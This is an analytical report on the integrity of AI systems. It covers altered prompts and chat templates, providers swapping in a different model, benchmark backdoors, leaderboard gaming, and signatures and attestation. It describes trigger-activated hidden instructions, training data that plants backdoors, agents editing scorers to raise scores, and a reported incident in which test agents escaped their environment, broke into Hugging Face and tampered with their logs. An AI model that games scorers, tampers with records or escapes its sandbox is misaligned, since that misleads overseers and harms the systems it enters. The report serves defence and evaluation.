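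Human review of templates might be practical. In April 2026, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. At ten minutes per template, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. After that, the site would only have to review new ones. Attackers could no longer assume that nobody would read their templates, although reviewers would miss some disguised instructions.

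### Tests that pass an altered system

In October, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, examined whether a company's usual tests would reveal a changed prompt or template. They gave AI systems 120 tasks, such as choosing a tool, applying a policy or keeping a secret. They then altered one part of each system at a time: the model, the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the retrieved documents, the supporting software, or the program that processes the final answer.

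The researchers judged the answers with fixed rules and with two language models, Qwen3-8B and the stronger GPT-5-nano.

| Judge | Answers accepted from unaltered systems | Answers accepted from altered systems |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% |

Su and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are worse at detecting tampering, because they accept more answers from altered systems. The table only partly supports this, because the language-model judges were more lenient with unaltered systems too. GPT-5-nano rejected answers from altered systems about 20 times as often as answers from unaltered ones (5.9 against 0.3 per cent), while the fixed rules rejected them only about five times as often. A rejection by GPT-5-nano was therefore better evidence of tampering, although it rejected fewer answers than the fixed rules did.

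Accepting an answer from an altered system isn't necessarily a mistake, since the answer may still be good. But GPT-5-nano did no better when the researchers asked it to look for signs of tampering. It flagged 54 per cent of answers from unaltered systems and 53 per cent of those from systems with an altered prompt.

In the most worrying result, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt that applied only when a trigger appeared. With Qwen2.5-7B, the altered system made the same decisions as the clean one on the ordinary tasks. On 58 questions containing the trigger, 81 per cent of its answers were harmful, because they revealed secrets or broke the policy. The rate was 48 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 100 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B. Su and colleagues say that harm rises with a model's capability. This is plausible because a more capable model follows hidden instructions more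 reliably, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

A better judge cannot solve this problem if the test questions never contain the trigger. Let *ε* be the average difference between the two systems' answers on the test questions, on a scale from 0 (the same answers equally often) to 1 (no answers in common). Su and colleagues prove that after *N* randomly chosen questions, the chance of raising an alarm about the altered system can exceed the chance of a false alarm by at most *Nε*. With 1,000 questions, the difference is at most 0.1 percentage points if *ε* is one in a million, and if *ε* is zero, asking more questions doesn't help.

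The researchers instead suggest recording a hash of each part of the system and comparing the parts in use with that record. The comparison detected all six kinds of change and identified the altered part. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the system prompt, so a person still had to decide whether each change mattered. When the researchers put the conditional instruction in the chat template, which they had left out of the record, every hash matched even though 86 per cent of triggered answers were harmful.

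### A different model under the same name

A company that rents a hosted model cannot check the model's hashes itself, and the provider may be running a different model from the one it advertises, simply because a cheaper model saves money on every request. A customer can look for this substitution by comparing the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed an early statistical test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They sent the same prompts to a service and to a reference copy of the model, then measured whether answers from the two sources differed more than answers from the same source. In summer 2024 they checked 31 services that offered four of Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar. Quantization, watermarking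 or a badly implemented setting could have caused the differences, so they were not proof of fraud.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to leading models in regions the developers don't serve, without disclosing where they send requests. These services appeared in 187 research papers. In closer tests of three of them, 11 of 24 combinations of reseller and model failed a check of the model's identity. On a set of medical questions, the official Gemini-2.5-flash scored 84 per cent and the resellers' versions about 37 per cent.

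Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with another model's typical answers supports the conclusion that a reseller substituted that model, but doesn't prove it or show that the reseller meant to deceive. They don't extend the result to the other 14 services. Even uncertainty damages the 187 papers, because readers can't tell which model produced the results.

Such tests are difficult mainly because honest services also vary. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), Cai and colleagues showed that this harmless variation makes simple comparisons of answers fail. Two methods from October 2026 are meant to handle the variation, or at least to make testing cheaper.

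*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that asks a service to choose at random from short lists, for example of numbers or colours. Language models are bad at this, and each model favours different options. If the model a service claims to run picks 7 in 40 per cent of its answers, it has only about a 0.2 per cent chance of picking 7 ten times or fewer in 50 requests, so a service that does so is probably running something else. The test combines five such questions, asked 50 times each, and costs less than 5 US cents. It had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models. But for some models it also flagged minor changes in settings, which it can't distinguish from a change of model.

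*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses a harder case, in which the provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The tester needs the advertised model's weights and uses them to score how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest provider's choice of settings tends to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute produces a few unusually high ones. The method corrects for the overall shift, then counts the answers that score more than three standard deviations above what is expected.

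TokenRhythm simulated audits of 200 requests in which a substitute answered one in ten. The method detected the substitution at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 7 per cent of audits. The 2024 test, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected substitution at this rate. But with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected the previous version of Qwen on the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests.

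A provider can also save money by running a quantized copy of the right model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that the choice of question matters a great deal here. With a small Qwen model, about 42 per cent of the quantized copy's answers to one type of question gave it away. For another type the figure was 6 per cent, hardly more than the false-alarm rate of about 5 per cent. If a share *ε* of requests goes to the copy and a share *q* of its answers reveal it, the number of requests needed to keep the chance of missing it down to *δ* is roughly

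ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

When the copy handles one request in ten, the better question needs about 72 requests for a 95 per cent chance of detection.

All these methods are better suited to catching a provider that cuts costs than one that wants to subvert a model. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, so a carelessly prepared replacement might fail the test. A provider that used an edited copy like those in the Lazarus study would be much harder to catch, because the edits barely change the model's ordinary answers. Miao and colleagues also warn that a provider might recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

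### Faults in memory

An attacker may also be able to alter weights while a model is running. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto did this on an Nvidia A6000 graphics processor. They used Rowhammer, a technique that accesses parts of a memory chip so often that electrical disturbance flips nearby bits.

Flipping a single bit of a weight stored in a common 16-bit format can change it from 0.5 to 32,768, which overwhelms the calculations around it. In the Toronto experiments, one flip reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

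The attacker must run a program on the same graphics processor as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share hardware. Reloading the model from disk would restore the weights. The main mitigation is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits so the hardware can detect and repair single flips. On the A6000, it slows some models by up to 10 per cent and takes up about 6 per cent of the memory. The experiment demonstrated sabotage that any user would notice. To subvert a model this way, the attacker would have to flip particular bits that produce a useful change, which is much harder.

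### Who can read what is running

Prompts and templates are the easiest parts of an AI system to read, but this helps only people with access to the version in use.

| What changes | Who can inspect it directly | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator | Look for odd answers, or read a published copy |
| Chat template | Anyone with the model's files, or the host of a rented model | Compare a downloaded template with the developer's |
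| Model behind a hosted service | The provider | Compare its answers with those of a trusted copy |
| Weights in memory | Whoever runs the machine | Look for a sudden fall in quality |

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), Anthropic and xAI were publishing their system prompts in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were not doing so for their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of some tools available to the model, and its prompt updates did not apply to businesses that used the model through its programming interface.

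A published prompt may also differ from the one in use. After the July incident, Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in the prompts it had published since May. xAI was copying prompts to the public site by hand, and Willison urged it to publish each new version automatically. Even then, outsiders would have to trust the company unless it also offered attestation, a technical way of proving what software a machine is running.

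A bank that runs its own model can compare the prompt and template with approved copies each time the assistant starts, and keep those copies where the people who edit the live system can't change them. A bank that rents the model can still do this for its own system prompt, but it has to trust the provider about any instructions added later and about which model reads them.

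## Tampering with the evaluation

Even a bank that tests a model exactly as its customers will use it has to trust the test. Tampering with an evaluation changes what people believe about a model without changing the model itself. Those beliefs determine which version a company releases and which one a bank buys. Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that those beliefs can also determine whether a product reaches the market, because the EU's AI Act requires benchmarking of high-risk systems for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

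A false result can hide any other tampering that an unaltered test would have revealed. If a clumsy edit has cut a model's accuracy by 20 points, an altered scorer can still report the old figure. Unaltered tests usually miss backdoors with rare triggers anyway, so an attacker who plants one has less need to tamper with the evaluation.

### What an attacker could alter

A benchmark is a set of test questions and a way of scoring the answers. Five parts of the evaluation process are open to tampering.

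| Part | What altering it could do | Who could reach it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Leave out the subjects on which the model misbehaves | The benchmark's maker, or whoever stores the questions | Compare them with a hash published earlier |
| Scoring code | Report a score that the answers did not earn | The developer's staff, or an AI agent with access to the code | Score the saved answers again with a clean copy |
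| Judge model | Accept bad answers | Whoever runs the judge | Have people mark a sample |
| Submitted model | Earn a score for a model that users never receive | The developer | Compare it with the released model |
| Published ranking | Move a model up or down regardless of its quality | The site's operators, voters, and developers who choose which scores appear | Recalculate it from the full record |

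A small change to an evaluation can be enough to let a failing model pass. Suppose the bank rejects any model that answers more than 5 per cent of 1,000 safety questions badly, and a model answers 60 of them badly. If someone deletes 20 of those 60 questions, the model answers 40 out of 980 badly, or 4.1 per cent, and passes.

### AI agents that can edit the scorer

Developers increasingly let AI agents run machine-learning experiments, in which the agent edits code, trains a model, reads the score and tries again. The scoring code is often in the same workspace as the files the agent is supposed to edit, so the agent can raise the score either by improving the model or by changing the scoring code.

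In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) measured how often an agent cheated by altering the scorer or using the test data during training. The agent's three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether film reviews were positive. They gave it a fresh workspace for each attempt and recorded its edits and the files that the training code read.

The researchers began with scripted attacks to find out what was possible under different protections. They ran 120 attempts under each protection with each of two language models, and the results were the same for both.

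| Protection | Altering the scorer | Using test data in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Scorer locked | Never succeeded | Always succeeded |
| Test data blocked | Always succeeded | Never succeeded |
| Both | Never succeeded | Never succeeded |

Atinafu and Cohen calculate the score with a clean copy of the scorer, stored where the agent can't edit it, so tampering with the original file doesn't affect the score. They call the lock on the scorer a hash lock, but the hash only records that an agent has changed the file.

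They then told agents to improve the score, without suggesting that they cheat. The agents tried to alter the scorer in about half the attempts and never used the test data. As before, locking the scorer prevented all the tampering, but it made a typical attempt take 25 to 31 per cent longer.

The 50 per cent figure is weak evidence of how other agents would behave. Atinafu and Cohen used two small, old models and counted any edit to the scoring file as an attempt to tamper, so some edits may have been mistakes. They also combined the results of two agent designs, and one design could account for most of the tampering. The experiment is better evidence for the protections, since the scripted attacks always worked without them.

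Cheating also makes much stronger models harder to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success, according to a July 2026 eWeek report. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure.

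### The July 2026 interference at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems. No person had told them to. Early accounts described the break-in at Hugging Face as an attempt to steal the test answers.

METR and Redwood Research, which investigated at OpenAI's request, reached a different conclusion, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They said the agents already had a way to produce answers and spent nearly all their effort on making the automated scorer accept those answers as legitimately obtained. This effort included a large project to tamper with the logs of the agents' own actions.

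In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that none of the log tampering it observed affected the records that its graders and monitors see. It found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not reply when asked whether this meant the agents had made some attempts.

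OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of this improved the agents' scores. The agents had read a public description of the test and anticipated that the scorer might check how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version did not. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most of the agents had already obtained an answer by cheating, and a scorer without that check would presumably have accepted it.

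The claim that the records survived intact rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation. METR and Redwood studied the agents' activity from 7 to 13 July, but the intrusion into OpenAI's systems peaked on 19 July. OpenAI can also report only the attempts it noticed. But the agents wrote very openly about their deception in their private reasoning, which would have made other attempts easier to find.

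The test probably contributed to the cheating. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. The 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Removing impossible tasks might therefore reduce the pressure to cheat and make the score more meaningful.

### Benchmarks that carry backdoors

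A benchmark's maker can also use it to change the models that developers build. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, studied attackers who exploit developers' desire for high scores. The attacker offers training data that raises a model's score on a benchmark but also plants a backdoor in the model. The attacker may release this data with their own benchmark or publish it separately as a way to score higher on someone else's.

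The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks using five versions of the attack. The benchmark score rose in all 30 combinations, and the backdoor worked on 82 to 100 per cent of triggered inputs. The attacker had altered 2 to 10 per cent of the examples.

Some developers use test questions to generate new training examples, then delete any that closely resemble the originals. This filtering is supposed to keep the test fair, but the backdoor still worked at least 90 per cent of the time after it.

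The higher scores are less impressive than the backdoors because, on two of the three tasks, Wu and colleagues compared the poisoned models with models that had received no extra training. Clean training data might have raised the scores just as much, in which case the attacker would have to compete with honest suppliers.

Wu and colleagues call this data poisoning, which is accurate for most of their experiments because the harm reaches the model through its training data. They exclude cases in which the developer uses the attacker's data only for testing. However, one version of the attack also tampers with the evaluation. The attacker controls both the training data and the test, and designs the test to reward a shortcut that the training data teaches, so the developer gets a backdoored model and a misleading score.

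A malicious benchmark can do harm without changing a model's weights. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work by Roesner and Kohno in which such a benchmark led to insecure code. Developers adjust the prompts and software around a model until its score improves, so a benchmark that rewards insecure code will lead them to prompts that produce it.

### Public rankings

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale where a model that leads by *d* points should win a share of its contests equal to

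1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in a ranking of AI models. Users were puzzled because the version available to them seemed worse than some models ranked below it. The likely explanation, according to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, is that Meta had entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

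Entering a special version resembles a swap attack in reverse, because the developer gives the substitute to the testers and the ordinary model to customers. Outsiders can catch this if they have the released model, and in this case ordinary users noticed that something was wrong.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the ranking more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using records of 2 million contests between 243 models. They found that the site let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before the release of Llama 4.

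Private testing can inflate a score even if all the versions are equally good. Each measured score is partly luck, and the highest of many scores is probably a lucky one. If the typical error (one standard deviation) is 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would gradually correct this error, but the company would still have learned which version voters on the site like best, and that may not be the best version for a bank.

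Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to the site's data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of it and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7 per cent. This matters because developers can train on the data. In one experiment, raising the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70 per cent lifted a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking. They disclosed this and said that the study grew out of their experience as competitors.

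LMArena disputed parts of the study. According to The Decoder, it said it ranks only the final public model and denied that submitting several versions automatically gives a company an advantage. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the Maverick case. Willison objected that LMArena had not addressed the main problem, which is that a company can test dozens of versions, keep the best one and hide the other scores.

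LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes a figure of 8.8 per cent for open models and gives 40.9 per cent instead. Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues count fully open-source models, at 8.9 per cent, separately from models that only have downloadable weights. Together the two groups come to 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also rejects a claim that private testing could add 100 points, saying the numbers behind it have nothing to do with its site.

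Voters could distort the ranking too. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that open voting sites are vulnerable to spam and automated votes, partly because they do not verify who is voting. Hiding the models' names makes rigging harder, since a dishonest voter may not know which answer to favour. Even so, if a model has won 1,500 of 3,000 contests against equal opponents, 100 false wins would raise its score by about 11 points. That could move it up several places where models' scores are close, but would have almost no effect where they are far apart.

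### Misleading scores without tampering

A score can be wrong even if nobody has interfered with the test. The most common reason is contamination, where test questions are in the model's training data. Developers who copy much of the public web also copy the tests published there. Wohnig and colleagues cite audits that found more than 45 per cent overlap on some question-answering benchmarks.

If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and can genuinely solve a share *a* of the rest, its expected score is

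*c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

With *a* at 60 per cent and *c* at 20 per cent, the model scores 68 per cent. The score is the same whether the developer trained on the test deliberately or by accident, so an investigator can't infer intent from it and would need other evidence, such as the developer's messages or a record of how the questions entered the training data.

OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and then used it to advertise its o3 model. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the benchmark's maker, Epoch AI, kept the funding quiet until the release, and that only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the questions. They think the arrangement undermines trustworthy evaluation. It gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI did.

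Ordinary evaluation settings can affect a model's score as much as cheating can. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), OpenAI researchers raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public part of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and by summarising old material instead of deleting it. Both scores are legitimate, but a reader who saw only one could badly misjudge the model.

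A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. It might hide a dangerous skill, or act safely only while someone is checking. The problem would then lie in the model, even if the questions, scorer and ranking were all sound.

| Cause of the misleading score | A check that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Altered scorer | Score the saved answers again with a clean copy |
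| Special version submitted | Repeat the test on the released model |
| Contamination | Use new questions of the same difficulty |
| Unusual settings | Repeat the test with the settings customers use |
| Model recognises the test | Compare its behaviour in tests and in real use |

Comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use is the least dependable of these checks, because the bad behaviour may be rare and a capable model may recognise the comparison as a test.

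### Verifiable evaluations

Most outsiders have to take a developer's test results on trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as giving very little confidence on their own. If the developer lets an outsider run the test, either the developer has to reveal the model's weights or the tester has to reveal the questions, which the developer could then use in training.

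Secure hardware offers a way around this. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's owner and can produce a signed statement of what software it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes loading the model, the questions and the scoring code into such an environment, running the test there and publishing the signed result in a public register.

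Google tried something similar in August 2026 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. AVERI, an AI evaluation institute, used unreleased safety questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the software that coordinated the tests.

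Google and the testers both approved the code before the encrypted weights and questions entered the secure environment, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers from its test, so Google had no opportunity to alter the scorer. But because the test ran in Google's cloud, the testers relied on the security of hardware that belonged to the company they were testing.

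Such a test can prove that a particular model gave particular answers to particular questions. If the scoring also runs inside the secure environment, the test can prove how the score was calculated. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that keeping the questions secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to behave well or hide its abilities only on those questions.

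Customers also need to know that they are using the model that passed. The developer could submit one version and release another, as Meta did with Maverick, or quantize the model after the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using secure hardware to compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model in service. In 2025 it estimated that this was one to four years away, and it was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough.

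Cryptographic proofs could reduce the reliance on secure hardware. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the model or the input. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), this still requires far too much computation for models with tens of billions of weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The company commits to a record of the whole calculation, then reveals a few entries for checking. The method assumes that the model was trained correctly, so a backdoored model could still produce a valid proof.

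When test questions are kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether they are fair. Wohnig and colleagues propose that the people who set a test publish hashes of the questions and answers in advance, then reveal a random sample afterwards. The hashes would stop anyone from changing a question once the results were in, and reviewers could check the sample for leaks or bias. If 20 of 1,000 questions were unfair, a sample of 100 would have about an 88 per cent chance of containing at least one, though the reviewers would still have to recognise it as unfair.

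None of these methods can make up for questions missing from the evaluation, so a backdoored model can still earn a valid certificate with an accurate score.

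## What hashes, signatures and records of origin can establish

A certificate from a sound evaluation is useful to the bank only if the model that passed is the one now answering its customers. A hash can show that a file is the same as an earlier one, and a signature shows who vouched for it. A provenance record describes how the file was made, and hardware attestation shows what software a machine is running. The table applies these checks to the model that a company trains, a volunteer quantizes and the bank deploys.

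| Stage | Check | What it proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company trains the model | Repeating the training | The declared data and code produce these weights | The declared data may contain poison |
| The company publishes it | Signature | Someone with the company's key vouched for these files | An insider may have altered the files before signing |
| The volunteer quantizes it | Provenance record | A named system made this version from a named original | An intruder may have been inside that system |
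| The bank downloads it | Hash | The bank has the files on the volunteer's list | The files may have been bad when the volunteer listed them |
| The bank runs it | Attestation | The machine loaded the approved software and weights | The bank may have approved a bad model |

A bad model can pass every one of these checks, because none of them shows that the model was sound to begin with. If the company trained it on poisoned data, everyone who handles the model afterwards can still sign, record and attest it honestly.

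### Signatures

To sign a model, a developer lists the hash of every file and adds a digital signature to the list. Anyone can then confirm that the list came from the holder of the private key and hasn't changed since. A signature is safer than a hash alone, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash posted beside it, but can't sign the new hash without the key.

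The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group with contributors from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends one signed list for the whole model, including its configuration and tokenizer files, instead of a separate signature for each file. The list has to be complete. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, an altered chat template produced harmful answers while every recorded hash still matched, because the record did not include the template.

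A developer can also sign statements about how it made the model or how the model scored on a test. The signature proves who made the statement, but not that the statement is true. If it turns out to be false, users at least know whom to stop trusting. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

An insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so CoSAI advises developers to sign it as early as possible and again when they publish it. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and ideally again just before loading it. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes the model has to sign the new version, because the old signature will not match it.

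CoSAI also claims that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious website altering a model on its way to the user, but this is true only for users who check the signature and know whose signature to expect. Someone who accepts any valid signature would also accept one from an impostor with a similar name.

Anyone who steals a signing key can sign malicious files with it. Sigstore, a free signing service, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that expire quickly and are tied to the signer's account. It records each signature in a public log, where a company can look for signatures it did not make. Many signatures also depend on the strength of 256-bit elliptic curves. If these curves are as weak as one cryptographer inferred in December, publishers will have to sign their models again by another method.

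### Who signs models in 2026

The main standard for signing models comes from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), working with Google, Nvidia and others. Nvidia has gone furthest in adopting it. According to CoSAI, every model Nvidia has published in its catalogue, NGC, since March 2025 is signed. The catalogue marks both versions of a Nemotron model that Nvidia released in August 2026 as signed.

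According to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving software automatically compares checksums, which are similar to hashes, but users need separate tools to verify the signature. Nvidia's figures on how many models it signs therefore don't show how many users check the signatures.

Other sites have done less. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) first says that Google's Kaggle, another site for sharing models, had integrated the standard, but later calls the work an experiment and a prototype. In the prototype, Kaggle would automatically sign each model during upload, using the uploader's account. The signature would prove which account uploaded the model, but users would still have to trust the account's owner.

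Hugging Face offers an older kind of signature, which covers a recorded change to a repository. Users can set it up themselves by following Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*. There seems to be no public count of how many of the site's roughly three million models have any kind of signature, but Verma and Patel say that developers rarely sign their models. OpenSSF adds that nothing on such sites shows whether an uploaded model matches what its developers meant to train.

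Customers who rent a model from OpenAI or Anthropic have no files whose signatures they could check.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

Microsoft (2026) reported on 2 June that attackers had published more than 90 malicious versions of 32 software packages belonging to Red Hat, a large software company. The attackers had broken into the automated pipeline that builds and publishes the packages, so the malicious versions carried authentic provenance signatures. A user who checked the signatures would only have confirmed that the packages came from Red Hat's pipeline.

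The malware stole passwords and keys, then used them to republish other packages that its victims maintained. Microsoft calls the provenance on these packages forged, although the malware obtained it through Sigstore, the same service that honest developers use.

SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explained a similar attack from three weeks earlier. On 11 May, attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, which makes tools for building websites, as part of the May campaign that also reached Mistral AI. The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's release process, where it took the credentials needed for signing. The provenance records listed the correct source code, process and build service, but couldn't show that someone else's code was also running in that process.

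SLSA says that npm, the site that distributes the packages, provides its Level 2, although several reports said the packages met Level 3. At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs its record of origin. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from affecting one another or accessing the signing credentials. According to SLSA, a service that met these requirements would have prevented the attack.

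SLSA has a reason to defend its own standard, but its explanation is convincing for TanStack, where the attackers relied on both weaknesses. It would not cover a July attack on AsyncAPI, another software project. Prabhu (2026) explains in *Coordinated AsyncAPI Supply Chain Attack* that the attacker gained permission to change the project's source code and let the real pipeline publish the result, again with valid provenance. Better isolation would presumably not have helped, because the code was already malicious when the build began.

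Other evidence could have exposed the TanStack attack. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, so an alert for packages published by failed runs would have revealed the problem within minutes. SLSA also suggests that independent groups rebuild packages from source on their own machines. If a build always gives the same result, the rebuilt package would differ from the malicious one.

These packages were ordinary software, and the attackers wanted credentials. But an intruder in a pipeline that converts or fine-tunes models could produce an altered model with an equally accurate record of origin.

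Signatures and records of origin mainly address the concern of practitioners who expect attacks through shared files and software. They work well against the easiest attacks, such as a fake repository with a famous name, because an impostor can't produce a record that leads back to the real developer. The attacks on Red Hat, TanStack and AsyncAPI got past these checks because the attackers had taken over the real developer's pipeline. An intruder did the same to LiteLLM in October, making its own system sign a malicious release.

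### Attestation and repeatable answers

After the bank has checked its files, an intruder could still make its servers load something else. Attestation is meant to detect this. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of the software as it loads, and of the weights if the system includes them, then signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built in. Someone elsewhere can compare the signed result with a list of approved versions.

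The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE, uses attestation to control who may run a model. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, the developer gives a customer access to confidential weights only if the customer's machine proves that it is running an approved serving program. This is meant to protect the developer's secrets, but the bank could use the same proof to check that nobody has replaced the program. The standard is still new, and its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, according to Pogorelec's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026).

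People who prioritize data poisoning make their main exception for an attacker who swaps the whole model. Attestation detects such a swap if it happens after approval, provided that the chip is secure and the attacker can't edit the approved list. It doesn't detect an altered system prompt unless the chip measures the prompt too.

Another way to check a running model is to repeat its computation. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that always gives exactly the same output for the same request under the same conditions. An auditor with the same model can then rerun a request and see whether the two outputs are identical, without a statistical test. This requires strict control over the machines, down to the exact version of the graphics driver.

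### Why training is harder to check

While a model is in service its weights stay the same, so one reference hash is enough for millions of requests. During training they change at every step. Leaving out some details, the weights after step *t* are

*W*ₜ = *U*(*W*ₜ₋₁, *D*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

where *D* is the batch of training examples, *r* is the random numbers used in that step, and *U* is the training code. Nobody knows what the hash of *W*ₜ should be until someone has done the calculation, so an auditor who wants to check a step has to repeat it.

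The repeated step must also match to the last digit, or the hash will be completely different. As with compiled models, rounding makes the result depend on the order of the additions, and different chips use different orders. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives a short calculation whose exact answer is 0.002. Nvidia's A100 chip gets this right, but its L40S gives zero. An honest company and auditor using different chips could therefore finish with different weights, and a dishonest company could blame a mismatch on the hardware.

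Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, solved this for a small language model by making every chip add numbers in the same order and round them the same way, and by fixing the order of the training examples. The researchers work at Gensyn, a company that develops the necessary software. They also made each random number depend only on the seed and the number's position, so a trainer could choose the seed but could not insert rigged numbers like those in Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs without changing the code.

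Gensyn trained the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion fragments of text in about 81,000 steps. It released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundred steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and compare the hashes. Repeating all the steps on one of the 48 chips Gensyn used would take about 2.4 years at the speeds it reports, so the researchers want many volunteers to check a few steps each.

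The number of steps the volunteers need to check depends on the kind of tampering. If a company secretly used extra data in 1 per cent of the steps, checking 300 random steps would give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But if someone replaced the weights once, between two steps, only one of the 81,000 steps would fail to match, and checking 1,000 at random would give about a 1.2 per cent chance of finding it. To rule out a single replacement, the volunteers together have to repeat the entire run.

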